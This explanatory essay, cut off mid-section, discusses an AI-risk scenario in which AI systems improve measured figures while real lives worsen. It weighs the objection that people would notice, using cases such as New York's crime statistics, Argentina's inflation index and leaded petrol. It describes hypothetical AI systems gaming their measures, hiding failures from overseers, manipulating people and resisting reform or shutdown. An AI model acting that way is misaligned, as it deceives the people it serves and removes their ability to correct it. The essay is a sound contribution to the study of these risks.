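# Would People Notice If AI-Run Systems Improved the Measures and Worsened Their Lives?

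## The scenario: measures improve while lives get worse

Much of the writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns sudden takeovers, in which a very capable machine overpowers the people who built it. Another scenario, here called the measurement scenario, is slower. AI systems gradually take over the running of companies, police forces and governments. People judge these systems by figures such as profit, reported crime and survey answers about life satisfaction, and the figures keep improving while the things they are meant to measure get worse. The best-known account is Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), a short essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. A common objection is that the decline could not stay hidden, because people know how their own lives are going. The strength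 of this objection depends on exactly what the scenario claims, which differs between versions.

### How a measure parts from its target

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of something harder to measure. Reported crime, for example, is a proxy for crime. Nobody can count every burglary and assault in a city, but a police department can count complaints, and in ordinary times complaints rise and fall roughly with crime. A proxy stands for a real outcome, which is how people's health, safety, wealth or relationships actually go, regardless of the measurements.

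Problems start when someone tries to improve the proxy itself. The number of reported crimes is the number of crimes multiplied by the share that victims report. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 crimes a year and a reporting share of 60%, there are 600 reports. A police chief ordered to halve that figure could prevent 500 crimes, which is slow and expensive. Or the chief could leave crime alone and reduce the reporting share to 30% by moving the complaints desk across town and having officers talk victims out of filing. If burglars then realize that nobody is chasing them, crimes might rise to 1,200 while the reporting share falls to 25%. The town would record 300 crimes, half as many as before, even though actual crime had risen by a fifth.

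A police chief with little time and few ideas may never think of lowering the crime figure by reducing reporting. The tactics that come to mind first, such as extra patrols, mostly reduce actual crime, so reported and actual crime fall together. But someone who can try ten thousand tactics, and who keeps whatever lowers the figure most per dollar, will sooner or later find the ones that affect reporting instead, because they are cheap. A target and enough attempts can produce this result without any malice. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

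Something like this has happened without any AI. Sam Clarke, in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), describes CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' promotion and pay. By Clarke's account, it made cities much safer at first. Later, officers under-reported crimes to keep the crime figures down, and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to keep their activity figures up. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke's source for all this is a podcast, so the numbers are weak evidence. Even if they are accurate, they are an example of a measure exaggerating an improvement, which is less serious than hiding a decline. Clarke does find it plausible, though, that the pressure on the figures left cities less safe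 than they would otherwise have been. He suspects that the tampering came to light because outsiders can see into human institutions reasonably well, and that tampering by AI systems would be harder to catch.

### What Christiano's essay describes

Christiano begins with a voter, Bob, and a candidate, Alice. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work, or build a good predictive model of Bob and search it for whatever moves him. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice can't work like that. No quick signal shows whether the help was any good, since that depends on whether Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. The helper has to understand the question. Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

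| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Lowering reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Raising wealth on paper | Raising people's effective control over resources |

The top two rows concern what people believe, and people need sound beliefs to spot trouble in the other three rows.

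The goals on the left are already easier to pursue. Machine learning, the method behind modern AI, widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. It also needs a great deal of feedback to learn from, and *Sam Clarke's Shortform* points out that developers can collect far more feedback on easily measured goals. So they train a system to reduce reported crimes even though they want to reduce crime itself. In Christiano's scenario, this spreads even if competition gets no fiercer than it is now. Organisations with easily measured goals benefit more from the new tools than other organisations do, and their share of money and influence grows.

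Then the proxies stop reflecting what they stood for. Companies that once profited by serving customers come to profit by manipulating them, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors who want to do some good with their gains end up with advisers who persuade them that they have done it. Police forces reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, eventually by hiding their failures and coercing people who complain. Legislation gets better at seeming to address problems, eventually by damaging people's ability to perceive them. In the last three cases, the later stage directly interferes with what people know.

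For a while, people notice when a proxy no longer tracks what they care about, and they improve it and add rules against the worst abuses. Christiano has since given an example in which AI financial advisers, trained to make their clients' balances grow, put the money into a Ponzi scheme. People can easily fix this by counting any gain later found to be fraudulent as a large loss and retraining the advisers, who then avoid such schemes. But the new target is still a proxy. The advisers have learned to avoid whatever people would eventually recognise as fraud, which is the same as avoiding fraud only as long as people can recognise it.

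The repairs eventually fail because that condition is no longer met. Every repair needs somebody who understands what went wrong and can think of a better measure. As automated systems come to deal mostly with one another, this becomes too hard for people to do unaided, and they hand it to AI systems as well. They have to judge those systems by results, so the repair work is also aimed at an easily measured target, perhaps a longer-term one, and the original problem recurs in the repair work itself. Eventually the systems oppose even large efforts to reform them. Clarke explains that if an automated police force has raised the public's reported sense of security, switching it off will probably lower that figure, so a system that optimises the figure has a reason to prevent the drop.

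Christiano calls the result "going out with a whimper". Humans lose control over where society is heading, and there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Part II of the essay, "going out with a bang", concerns AI systems that come to seek influence for its own sake and eventually escape human control in a cascade of failures. That is a different problem, because those systems stop delivering even the results people can measure.

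The scenario is not a forecast from data. Even readers who admired the essay found it light on concrete detail, and Christiano's own median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Sceptics have also asked why a system clever enough to bury a crime survey, win over voters and outmanoeuvre reformers would settle for improving the crime figures, when it must understand what "prevent crime" means. Christiano replies that it would understand, but that people choose which systems to keep by looking at results, and a system that aims to look good to whoever is checking will pass the same checks as one that aims to do good. That seems right, but it shows only that selection by results won't reliably produce systems that aim to do good. It doesn't show how often selection would produce the other kind, which Christiano himself treats as an open empirical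 question.

### Three versions of the story

The bleakest version of the scenario emerged in retelling. Reported economic output is rising fast, reported crime is down, and life satisfaction and approval of Congress are up. In fact, crime continues, little gets built, and people's lives are miserable. People believe otherwise because AI systems supply nearly everything they know about the world beyond their immediate surroundings. The objection applies most strongly to this hidden-misery version, because people experience their own misery directly. The life satisfaction figures are also hard to account for, since they come from asking people how satisfied they are. For them to rise while lives are miserable, either miserable people must sincerely say they are content, or something must alter their answers before the statistics are compiled. Both are conceivable, but the retelling doesn't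 explain how either would happen.

Christiano's essay makes a weaker claim that is harder to refute. In it, many ordinary people already have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong". There may be large populist movements for reform, but they mostly push in the wrong direction. A few states do slow the adoption of AI, and then fall behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion is sincerely divided over whether things are going well, partly because people "really will be getting richer for a while", and partly because what is happening looks so much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some will argue in good faith that the AI systems' goals are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Clarke adds that people who think things are fine can cite every official figure, since the systems are improving those figures, while people who disagree may have only a feeling to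 go on.

In this unease version of Christiano's scenario, people do notice, at least dimly, so saying that they would notice doesn't contradict it. An objector has to show that people would notice clearly enough, and aim their response well enough, to change the outcome.

In later remarks, Christiano continues the story past the end of the essay. After explosive economic growth that people cannot follow, they try to replace their AI systems and fail. The failure might be obvious, or everything might look fine to them because they have permanently lost the ability to perceive the real world or act in it effectively. Christiano has also imagined the period before this as rather pleasant. People are healthier and happier in every way they can measure, and the safeguards are so thorough that they catch problems for years. Then the safeguards fail all at once, leaving no trace in any report. The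 objection barely applies to the version in which people lose their perception, because they have no worsening in their daily lives to notice before the breakdown and can't notice anything after it. This version's weakness is that people must first have let the AI systems build, run and inspect nearly every instrument they might have used to check on them, and during that time they could still have acted.

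The versions also differ on how badly off people end up, which the essay leaves vague. Clarke sets out four possibilities. Humans might slowly dwindle to extinction, much as insect species do now. They might be free of disease and ageing but spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds, with no real freedom or understanding. They might live better than people do today, while their values are only one influence among many on the long-term future. Or the proxies, with enough correction along the way, might capture much of what people care about, and life would be very good, if still short of what it could have been. Clarke thinks Christiano had something like the third in mind, and doesn't see why it should be the most likely. If that reading is right, part of the dispute goes away. People who live better than their parents did, and have only lost their say over the distant future,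 have no decline in their own lives to detect, so the objection that people would notice one doesn't apply to them. Whether their situation counts as a catastrophe depends on how much that lost say is worth.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks whether people would notice and coordinate to stop a broader process, in which AI displaces human labour and judgement across the economy, culture and the state. It answers "Not necessarily". It argues that companies that gain from replacing people will use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion in favour of the change, and that people may stay prosperous in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks.

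## The objection: people know how their own lives are going

The detection objection holds that the measurement scenario fails because people would notice their real outcomes getting worse and would correct the cause. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice in time, but where daily life is concerned, that doubt runs against common sense. A family knows when it can't pay its rent, and a shopkeeper who has had three break-ins in a year won't be convinced by crime figures that the street is safe.

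### From a worse life to a correction

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. People feel the decline. When their health, safety, wealth or relationships get much worse, they know it from their own lives.
2. They compare it with the past, and recognise that things used to be better.
3. They combine their experiences, and learn that the trouble is general and not their own bad luck.
4. They find the cause, which is that AI systems are improving the measures at the expense of what the measures stand for.
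5. They act in time, while they can still change or replace those systems.

If all five hold, no large decline in real outcomes can become permanent.

Suppose an AI system runs a region's hospitals, and officials judge it by how soon patients go home after surgery. The average stay drops from five days to two, partly because the system discharges people before they can walk properly. A woman with a new knee is still limping a year later. She feels the limp, but to recognise a decline she has to know how people used to fare after this operation, perhaps because her mother had it in 2015 and was hiking by the summer. Then she has to find out whether other patients limp too, since some knee operations always go badly. If many do, somebody has to work out whether the cause is early discharge, a bad batch of implants or a shortage of physiotherapists. To fix the problem, the region has to be able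 to overrule the system, or to go back to managers who still know how to run a hospital.

The discharge policy stays in place if any step in this sequence fails. If the woman doesn't remember better results, she concludes that limping is normal after a knee replacement. If she never meets the other patients, she blames her own knee. The region may notice the pattern but sue the implant maker, or correctly identify the policy as the cause but find that nobody can run the wards without the software.

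If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, all five would work only about a third of the time. But a society can try repeatedly, and only a few people need to succeed, because a few statisticians or reporters can do the combining and the tracing for millions. If the chance of completing all five steps were 10% every year, the chance of doing so at least once in twenty years would be 88%. In the measurement scenario, however, the yearly chance shrinks as AI systems take over the news, the statistics and the repair work. If it started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of ever succeeding would stay below 19%. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute is about which of the last two calculations is closer to the truth.

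Severity helps the objector here. A slightly worse knee is easy to overlook, and ten thousand people who can't walk are not.

### Ngo's version

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this objection in 2021 while reviewing several ways advanced AI might go wrong. He argued that new technology usually does more good than harm, and that people tend to restrict the uses that hurt them. He admitted that the second tendency is less reliable, since many harmful uses continue. But Christiano's story involves harm on an unprecedented scale, so Ngo expected unprecedented support for stopping whatever was causing it. Tom Davidson makes a similar argument, that people can deal with such problems as they emerge. Ngo also pointed out that governments already regulate finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller risks.

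Christiano had imagined AI police hiding their failures, and Ngo asked how they would stop surveys and academic studies from revealing the real extent of those failures. He thought developers would struggle even to train a system on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest some months later. If the AI police did suppress the surveys, by planning ahead and defeating everyone who objected, Ngo thought they would be capable agents with bad aims rather than a narrow tool that pushes up one easily measured number. Such agents are a more familiar worry about AI.

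Ngo also doubted that an automated economy would be so hard to understand. In today's economy, central planners can't see many of the quantities that matter most. Software could track far more of them, and machine learning could help people analyse the results. For the story to come true, people would have to understand the economy so poorly that they missed "a disaster occurring", rather than just being confused about parts of it.

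Ngo later added a note that he no longer fully endorsed this part of his argument, because he had apparently misread the story. He thought it was about competition pushing organisations to adopt narrow AI tools, which score well on one measure but have no wider understanding of the world. Christiano replied that he had never meant to limit the story to narrow tools. The AI systems in it may understand the world in detail and plan accordingly.

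The correction weakens the point about surveys, because a system that understands what a crime survey is, and how the results would affect its standing, might well find a way to interfere. But the correction doesn't affect Ngo's expectation that people would resist something this harmful, or his doubt that they could fail to notice it.

In the exchange that followed, Ngo offered a better argument. Developers need cheap training feedback because they collect it so many times. People deciding whether to keep a system running need to check it only occasionally, so they can spend much more on each test. One participant guessed that such a test could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. For example, a city might train its police software on complaint counts and judge it each year by sending interviewers to 10,000 homes. The interviews would be an independent check, meaning a source of information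 about real outcomes that the systems being judged neither produce nor influence. Ngo argued that the software would not have learned to game the interviews, because nobody had trained it on them.

Christiano answered that people would also choose between systems by their results on the expensive test, and that developers would design their training with that test in mind. The interviews would gradually become a target as well. Ngo thought this pressure would be very weak because it works so slowly. A city that reviews its police software once a year makes ten choices in a decade, while training makes a vast number of small adjustments in weeks. He seems right about the speed, but whenever a city uses a check to correct its software, it also rewards whatever passes the check, so the check becomes a little less independent each time.

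### Dantzig's diet

An earlier version of the objection relies on history. *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* (Grue_Slinky, 2019), a pseudonymous online post, tells the story of George Dantzig, a mathematician who worked for the US military. In the late 1940s he invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a problem when both the goal and the limits are simple sums. It made a large class of problems solvable for the first time, and Dantzig decided to use it to plan his own diet. He collected careful data on foods and told his wife that he would eat whatever the computer prescribed, starting that evening.

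The computer's diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods and tried again, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several more rounds went no better, so he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

Grue_Slinky thinks this is what normally happens. People with a powerful new method try it on everything, quickly notice where it doesn't give them what they wanted, and stop using it there. For example, people have mostly used computers for problems they actually wanted to solve, and they still care about love, honour and justice. Someone watching the first computers around 1950 might have feared that people would neglect these values because nobody can reduce them to arithmetic.

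One reply is that Dantzig could try the method at almost no risk, because the computer gave him advice that he could read before he ate anything. The AI systems in Christiano's story act on their own, and may do something unexpected before anyone checks. Their errors are also likely to be subtler than 500 gallons of vinegar, and developers may have to deploy the systems to find out what they do.

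The other steps were just as easy for Dantzig. He had set the goal, he would have had to drink the vinegar himself, and he knew exactly which program had suggested it. He didn't have to compare notes with other people or win an election to go back to normal food. His repairs are less encouraging, because each one removed the absurdity he had spotted and let in another, much as Christiano expects with AI systems. He avoided a bad diet because he could drop the method altogether.

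Grue_Slinky also asked why there was no particular sign of the scenario beginning after a decade of companies using a lot of machine learning. That was a fair question in December 2019, but AI then played a very small part in the economy. In the scenario, AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and nothing in history comes close to that. So the lack of early signs was weak evidence, and so are most precedents, including the ones that favour Christiano.

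### Reported feelings and later departures

The objection assumes that people's reports about their own lives carry some information. Many economists have suspected that they don't, because a happiness score of 7 out of 10 has no unit and nobody can observe the feeling directly to check it. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) compared such scores with what people did next.

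Kaiser and Oswald used yearly surveys that had followed the same people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for between 20 and 34 years, depending on the country, which gave them about 700,000 observations. Respondents rated how satisfied they were with their home, partner, job and health, usually from 0 to 10 or from 1 to 7. Kaiser and Oswald then looked at who moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the following year.

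In all four areas and all three countries, people who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave or end up in hospital, and the relationship was nearly linear. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that workers who rated their job 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting. The pattern held when the researchers compared each person with themselves in other years and adjusted for changes in income and family, so gloomy people who move a lot can't be the whole explanation.

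The researchers also compared the single rating with a set of facts about the person, including income, employment, education, marital status, number of children and region. The rating was the better predictor in 9 of 12 cases, though often by very little. For jobs in the UK, the model with the rating explained 4.4% of the variation in who left, against 2.0% for the model with the facts. For homes in Germany, the figures were 9.1% and 8.9%. Two of the three exceptions concerned hospital stays, even though the set of facts included nothing medical. Of the four areas, health provides the least support here for the claim that people know best how they are doing.

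This study used behaviour as an independent check on people's ratings. People who had given low numbers were more likely to leave a job or a marriage, which is much harder than filling in a 3. Other researchers have objected to the paper's suggestion that people can sense a "reliable numerical scale" for their feelings, but the detection objection requires only that lower numbers go with worse situations, which they do.

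Departures could therefore expose a false satisfaction figure. If reported job satisfaction kept rising while more people quit, somebody would have to explain the contradiction. But this check works only while people have somewhere better to go, and workers have much less reason to leave if every employer has got worse in the same way. The ratings may also stay level through a slow decline if people's expectations fall along with their circumstances. In addition, nobody was trying to raise these particular ratings.

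### Argentina's inflation figures

In 2006, inflation in Argentina was above 10% for a second year, and the government was pressing its statistics agency to change its methods to produce a lower rate. In early 2007, the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index. Official monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. Over the following years, inflation was between 15% and 30% a year, and the official rate was about 10 percentage points lower than other estimates.

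The official inflation figures did not mislead households. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016), in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, compared the official rate with a university's national survey of how much inflation people expected over the next year. These expectations soon diverged from the official figures and followed the unofficial ones.

In December 2012 the three economists tested how people used a figure they distrusted. In an online survey of 3,138 people, they told randomly chosen groups that inflation over the past year had been about 10%, 20% or 30%, and attributed the number either to the official agency or to unofficial sources. All six messages were true, since both kinds of source had published several indicators. A control group got no number, and then everyone estimated inflation.

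People who ignored official statistics would have given the same answers whichever official number they saw. In fact they gave higher answers after higher numbers, but they corrected for the bias first. An official 10% had about the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% about the same as an unofficial 30%. This fits a simple model of learning:

new belief = (1 − w₁ − w₂) × old belief + w₁ × unofficial rate + w₂ × (official rate − suspected bias)

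The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on how precise each source seems. Someone who suspects that an official figure of 10% has a bias of −10 points treats it as 10 − (−10) = 20%.

The same model shows how people come to suspect a bias. When an official figure looks too low, it may be false, or it may have been honestly reported and come out low by chance. People learn which it is quickly if they have precise information of their own, but slowly if they have only a vague memory of what things used to cost.

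Argentines got good information from unofficial indices. One used online prices from large retailers, and in March 2008 its website showed inflation at three times the official rate. Bevacqua's think tank produced another using the agency's old method. Provinces not aligned with the federal government kept publishing their own figures. When the government began fining private economists in 2011, opposition members of Congress, who had immunity from prosecution, published an average of the private estimates. The unofficial indices gave similar results despite their different data and methods.

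The official numbers also contradicted one another. The agency published a second price measure, the GDP deflator, which is used to remove inflation from figures for national output. It stood near 20%. Cavallo and colleagues explain that the government couldn't bring it down to 10% without implying that the economy was growing by more than 15% a year, which nobody would have believed. Anyone who falsifies one statistic has to falsify related ones too, and eventually some of them become absurd. An AI system that wanted to hide a decline would face the same difficulty, though it might be better at keeping the false figures consistent.

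Shopping experience was a poor substitute for price indices. In 2013 the government froze the prices of many common products, and Cavallo and colleagues asked customers outside a large supermarket how prices had changed. Prices had moved very differently for products covered by the freeze and those that weren't, but the customers hadn't noticed, even though they bought these products regularly and inflation was front-page news. They no doubt knew from experience that life was getting more expensive, but the evidence that the official rate was 10 points too low came from people who collected thousands of prices and calculated inflation from them.

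The experiment's volunteers were not typical Argentines. About 61% had a college degree, compared with 16% of the population, and only 24% had voted for the president, compared with 54%. The results looked similar after the researchers reweighted the sample to match the country. Distrust also made people slow to believe good news. Between December 2012 and July 2013, unofficial inflation fell by 5 points, while expected inflation rose by 1 point.

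Argentina's case strongly supports the objection's claim that people would notice. The first four steps took months. Employees of the agency exposed the interference publicly, newspapers carried alternative estimates within the first year, and everybody knew whom to blame. But the fifth step took almost nine years, as the false index continued until a newly elected government suspended it in December 2015.

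### New York's crime figures

A survey of retired officers provides better evidence about CompStat in New York than the podcast Clarke relied on. In 2012, Eterno, Verma and Silverman emailed an anonymous questionnaire to 4,069 retired New York officers, as reported in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (2014). Nearly half replied, and 1,770 replies were usable. Retired officers had worked within the system, and the department could no longer easily punish them for talking.

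Because the department introduced CompStat in 1994, Eterno and colleagues compared officers who had retired before that year with two later groups. They asked whether the officers personally knew of crime reports changed to make the figures look better, and how much pressure precinct staff had felt from superiors.

| Year of retirement | Knew of altered reports | Pressure to downgrade serious crimes (1 to 10) | Pressure to report crime accurately (1 to 10) |
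|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 5.63 | 5.28 |

The jump came in the last period, some years after CompStat began. Retirees said that officers recorded a burglary as a trespass and a stolen wallet as lost property. They said officers also split a robbery into a theft and an assault, two lesser offences that were not counted in the headline figure. The Society Pages, a sociology website, carries a press account of similar research, in which retirees said that commanders or their aides sometimes went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints.

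The survey can't show how many reports officers altered, because it asked whether people knew of any cases, and their knowledge could be second-hand. Hospital records suggest the problem was large. Between 1999 and 2006, emergency-room visits for assault in the city rose from 25,181 to 47,779, while the police reported a substantial decline. Visits for assaults with firearms rose from 224 to 514. Part of the increase could come from hospitals recording assaults more fully, but the increase would still be unlikely if assaults were becoming much rarer.

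Other evidence came from working officers. Adrian Schoolcraft secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come back to the station. Rutgers' *The Crime Numbers Game*, a review of a book by Eterno and Silverman, adds a leaked internal report on one precinct and statements by police unions. The independent evidence that exposed the figures thus came from hospital records and police insiders, and much less from the public. A victim knows that an officer took down her complaint, but she rarely learns whether he filed it as a burglary or a trespass, and she can't tell from one case what is happening across the city.

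The department took years to respond. Two police unions announced in March 2004 that officers were downgrading crimes. A former federal prosecutor who chaired the city's anti-corruption commission asked to see the crime reports, and resigned in 2005 after the police refused and the mayor declined to overrule them. In early 2011 the police commissioner ordered a review under pressure from the research on retirees and the coverage of Schoolcraft's tapes (Morganteen, 2013). DNAinfo's *NYPD audit finds thousands of crimes were downgraded* (2013) describes the outcome, which included praise for the department's auditing as "robust". By then, Schoolcraft had suffered retaliation for speaking up.

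The altered reports are compatible with a large, real fall in crime in New York. City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute think tank, has attacked Eterno and Silverman for suggesting that the fall was imaginary. So the case shows that people can expose a measure that overstates progress even when life may be getting better. This is arguably harder than exposing one that hides a disaster, since fewer people have a reason to complain.

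It is less clear that the same methods would work on AI police. Clarke thought AI tampering would be harder to catch, but the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people can inspect the inside of an AI system more easily than a human brain. Shah thought outsiders might see into the department about as well as they do now if AI systems replaced officers one at a time and communicated in ordinary language. A single system that replaced the whole department would probably be harder to follow. Clarke accepted the distinction, but suspected that competition might push institutions towards designs that suit AI better and people understand less. In New York, much of the evidence came from retired officers and a patrolman with a hidden recorder. A fully automated department would have neither, so somebody would have to build in another way for inside information to get out.

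## What one person can feel and what only counting can show

The assault victims in New York's emergency rooms each felt their own injuries, but people could see that assaults were rising only when someone counted the visits. The strength of the detection objection depends on how much of a decline people feel directly and whether someone reliable counts the rest.

### Harm and the risk of harm

People can feel pain and breathlessness, but not a raised risk. Someone whose yearly chance of a heart attack has gone from 1% to 2% feels no different. People usually can't feel high blood pressure or low doses of many poisons either. That may be why health ratings did worst in Kaiser and Oswald's surveys.

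People know when they have been assaulted, but they can easily miss a change in the chance of it happening. If a household's yearly chance of a burglary rises from 2% to 3%, it can expect one about every 33 years instead of every 50, and hardly anyone lives in one house long enough to notice the difference. People rely instead on their neighbours and the news, and they are often wrong about whether crime is rising.

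A family knows when it can't pay a bill, but it doesn't experience the balance of its pension account until it tries to draw the pension. Investors in a Ponzi scheme get reassuring statements for years and discover that they own nothing when they ask for their money back. This is the gap between wealth on paper and effective control over resources, the last of Christiano's five pairs of goals. Argentine shoppers had a milder version of the problem, because they needed an index to learn how fast prices were rising.

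Direct experience may be most useful for judging relationships. People know when they are lonely, and a friendship that both friends enjoy is usually a good one. But nobody can feel that a partner is lying, or that a friend's affectionate messages come from the friend's software. And a lonely man can't tell from his own loneliness whether half the town feels the same, so he may well blame his personality.

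People mostly feel harm once it has reached them. They don't feel a change in the odds of harm, and they can't feel whether an asset or a promise will hold when they need it.

### How long it takes to notice extra deaths

Suppose something raises everybody's yearly risk of dying from 1.0% to 1.2%. In a country the size of the United States, with about 340 million people, that means 680,000 extra deaths a year. A woman who knows 150 people well enough to hear when one of them dies should then expect 1.8 deaths a year among them, up from 1.5.

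The actual number of deaths varies by chance from year to year, so one bad year gives her very little evidence that the risk has risen. She would have a year with four or more deaths about once every 15 years at the old risk and about once every 9 years at the new one.

She could keep count for longer, and conclude that the risk has risen only if the total is so high that luck alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test. Suppose she also wants an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion if the risk really has risen, which is called 80% power. If she expects *b* deaths a year at the old risk and *a* deaths a year at the new one, she needs roughly

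years = ((1.645 × √b + 0.842 × √a) ÷ (a − b))²

The square roots measure how much a yearly count of deaths typically varies by chance. The two constants correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With b = 1.5 and a = 1.8, the answer is about 110 years.

Because the formula squares the difference between *a* and *b*, bigger harms show up much sooner. The last column of the table gives the time for a town of 10,000 people that counts all its deaths.

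| New yearly risk (old risk 1.0%) | Deaths a year among 150 people | Time for one person to tell | Time for the town to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1.8 | 110 years | 20 months |
| 1.5% | 2.25 | 19 years | 3 to 4 months |
| 2.0% | 3 | 5 years | 1 month |
| 3.0% | 4.5 | 2 years | 9 days |

A register of a million people would show about 12,000 deaths in the first year instead of about 10,000. A total of that size typically varies by about 100 by chance, so the increase would be obvious to anyone who looked at the register.

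The 110-year figure is optimistic in some ways, because it assumes the woman knows the old rate exactly, lives for more than a century after the change, and has friends who don't get older. But she would also hear how people died, and a small harm is hardest to notice when it adds deaths from familiar causes. If all the extra deaths came from an illness nobody had seen before, one or two might be enough to worry her, and she could expect the first within about three years.

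Some people also count many cases as part of their job. An undertaker who serves 20,000 people would go from 200 funerals a year to 240, and by the same formula could detect the increase within about ten months. Nurses and life insurers are in a similar position. This strengthens the objection considerably, because experiences can be combined without waiting for a government office. It helps less in a society where AI systems run the wards and write the insurance policies, because the systems being judged would then be the ones able to detect the change.

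People feel large harms, then, but detecting small, widespread ones takes counting. If the risk triples, the woman can tell in about two years, and she will probably be frightened long before a statistician would say the evidence justifies it. This makes the hidden-misery version of the scenario hard to believe as far as feeling goes, but it doesn't rule out a version in which AI systems do a little damage to everybody.

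### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol did a little damage to almost everybody for decades. Oil companies first sold it in the United States in 1923, and lead from the exhaust got into children's blood and harmed their developing brains. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had, as young children, at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which doctors in 2015 would follow up a case. They estimated the total loss at 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 points per person and 5.9 points for people born between 1966 and 1970.

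Parents had little chance of seeing this. Symptoms such as stomach pain and clumsiness typically become visible at around 60 micrograms, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, and in the 1970s the US Centers for Disease Control also used 60 as its threshold for concern. A child with 20 micrograms looked healthy. Comparing children with their classmates didn't help, because the classmates had lead in their blood too. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a national survey from between 1976 and 1980 that found more than 5 micrograms in 99.8% of young children.

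The lead poisoning that doctors could see made it harder to deal with the cases they could not see. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, an account of the first rules against lead in petrol, reports that specialists in the 1950s and 1960s associated lead poisoning with children made severely ill by old paint. Many people in public health doubted that petrol mattered much and feared that a campaign against it would take attention and money away from the paint.

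In 1979, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues produced the first convincing evidence that lead does harm at lower levels. They measured the lead in the teeth of children who had no symptoms, and found that those with more lead did worse on IQ tests and behaved worse at school. Practically no child was free of lead, so they had to compare children with more lead to children with less, which nobody could have done from memory or common sense.

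The figure of 824 million is uncertain. There were no national blood tests for lead before 1976, so McFarland and colleagues estimated earlier children's lead levels from petrol consumption. They then calculated the IQ loss, without testing anyone's IQ, by multiplying the lead levels by a loss per microgram taken from earlier research. Any error in that rate would also make the total wrong. But even half that loss would be enormous for a harm that people couldn't feel.

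The same thing happened in China. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* explains that people there considered lead poisoning a problem of industrialised countries until researchers tested children in Shanghai between 1988 and 1996. Shanghai began to phase out leaded petrol in 1997. The share of its children with more than 10 micrograms fell from 57.8% to 25.7% within a year, an improvement that the children couldn't feel either.

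### Flint's water

Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to the Flint River in April 2014, and residents were soon complaining that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. They were right, but lead in water has no colour or smell. *A Case Study of Environmental Injustice* argues that families could not have known about the lead without tests, and that the contamination would probably have continued if nobody had made it public. In 2015 outside researchers tested the water and children's blood and found the lead. The city stopped using the river that October.

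The rise in blood lead was small for any one child. The share of children with more than 5 micrograms went from 2.5% to 5%, according to *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes*, and the average level rose by about 0.5 micrograms, which is similar to the ordinary difference between winter and summer in Flint. Some local doctors think the tests understate what happened. Lead doesn't stay in the blood for long, and children's routine tests come at an age that can miss exposure from water, so Cambri, Goldsworthy and colleagues (2024), in *Flint Tooth Fairy (Flint Assessment of In-Utero and At-Risk Young)*, set out to measure lead in baby teeth instead.

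The choice of years to compare also affects what counting can show. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* shows that the share of Flint's children with raised lead levels fell from 5.42% in 2011 to 1.85% in 2019, with a brief increase in the summer of 2014. Comparing only 2011 with 2019 would miss that increase.

In Flint, both feeling and counting helped reveal the harm. Residents demanded tests because the water was foul, and the tests found something they hadn't been able to detect. Parents in the 1960s had no comparable warning, and the harm went on for decades, compared with a year and a half in Flint.

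### Midlife deaths in the United States

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that death rates among white non-Hispanic Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since 1999, after decades of decline. The extra deaths came mainly from drug overdoses, suicide and alcoholic liver disease, mostly among people without a degree. The yearly rate rose from roughly 380 deaths per 100,000 people to roughly 415. By the formula above, someone with 150 friends in this group would need more than a thousand years to detect a rise that small.

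People had noticed the trouble itself. Families knew when they lost someone to an overdose, and doctors filled in the death certificates. *Unpacking Psychological Vulnerabilities in Deaths of Despair* describes a long-running national survey in which poorer adults reported much worse moods and much lower satisfaction with life in the early 2010s than in the mid-1990s.

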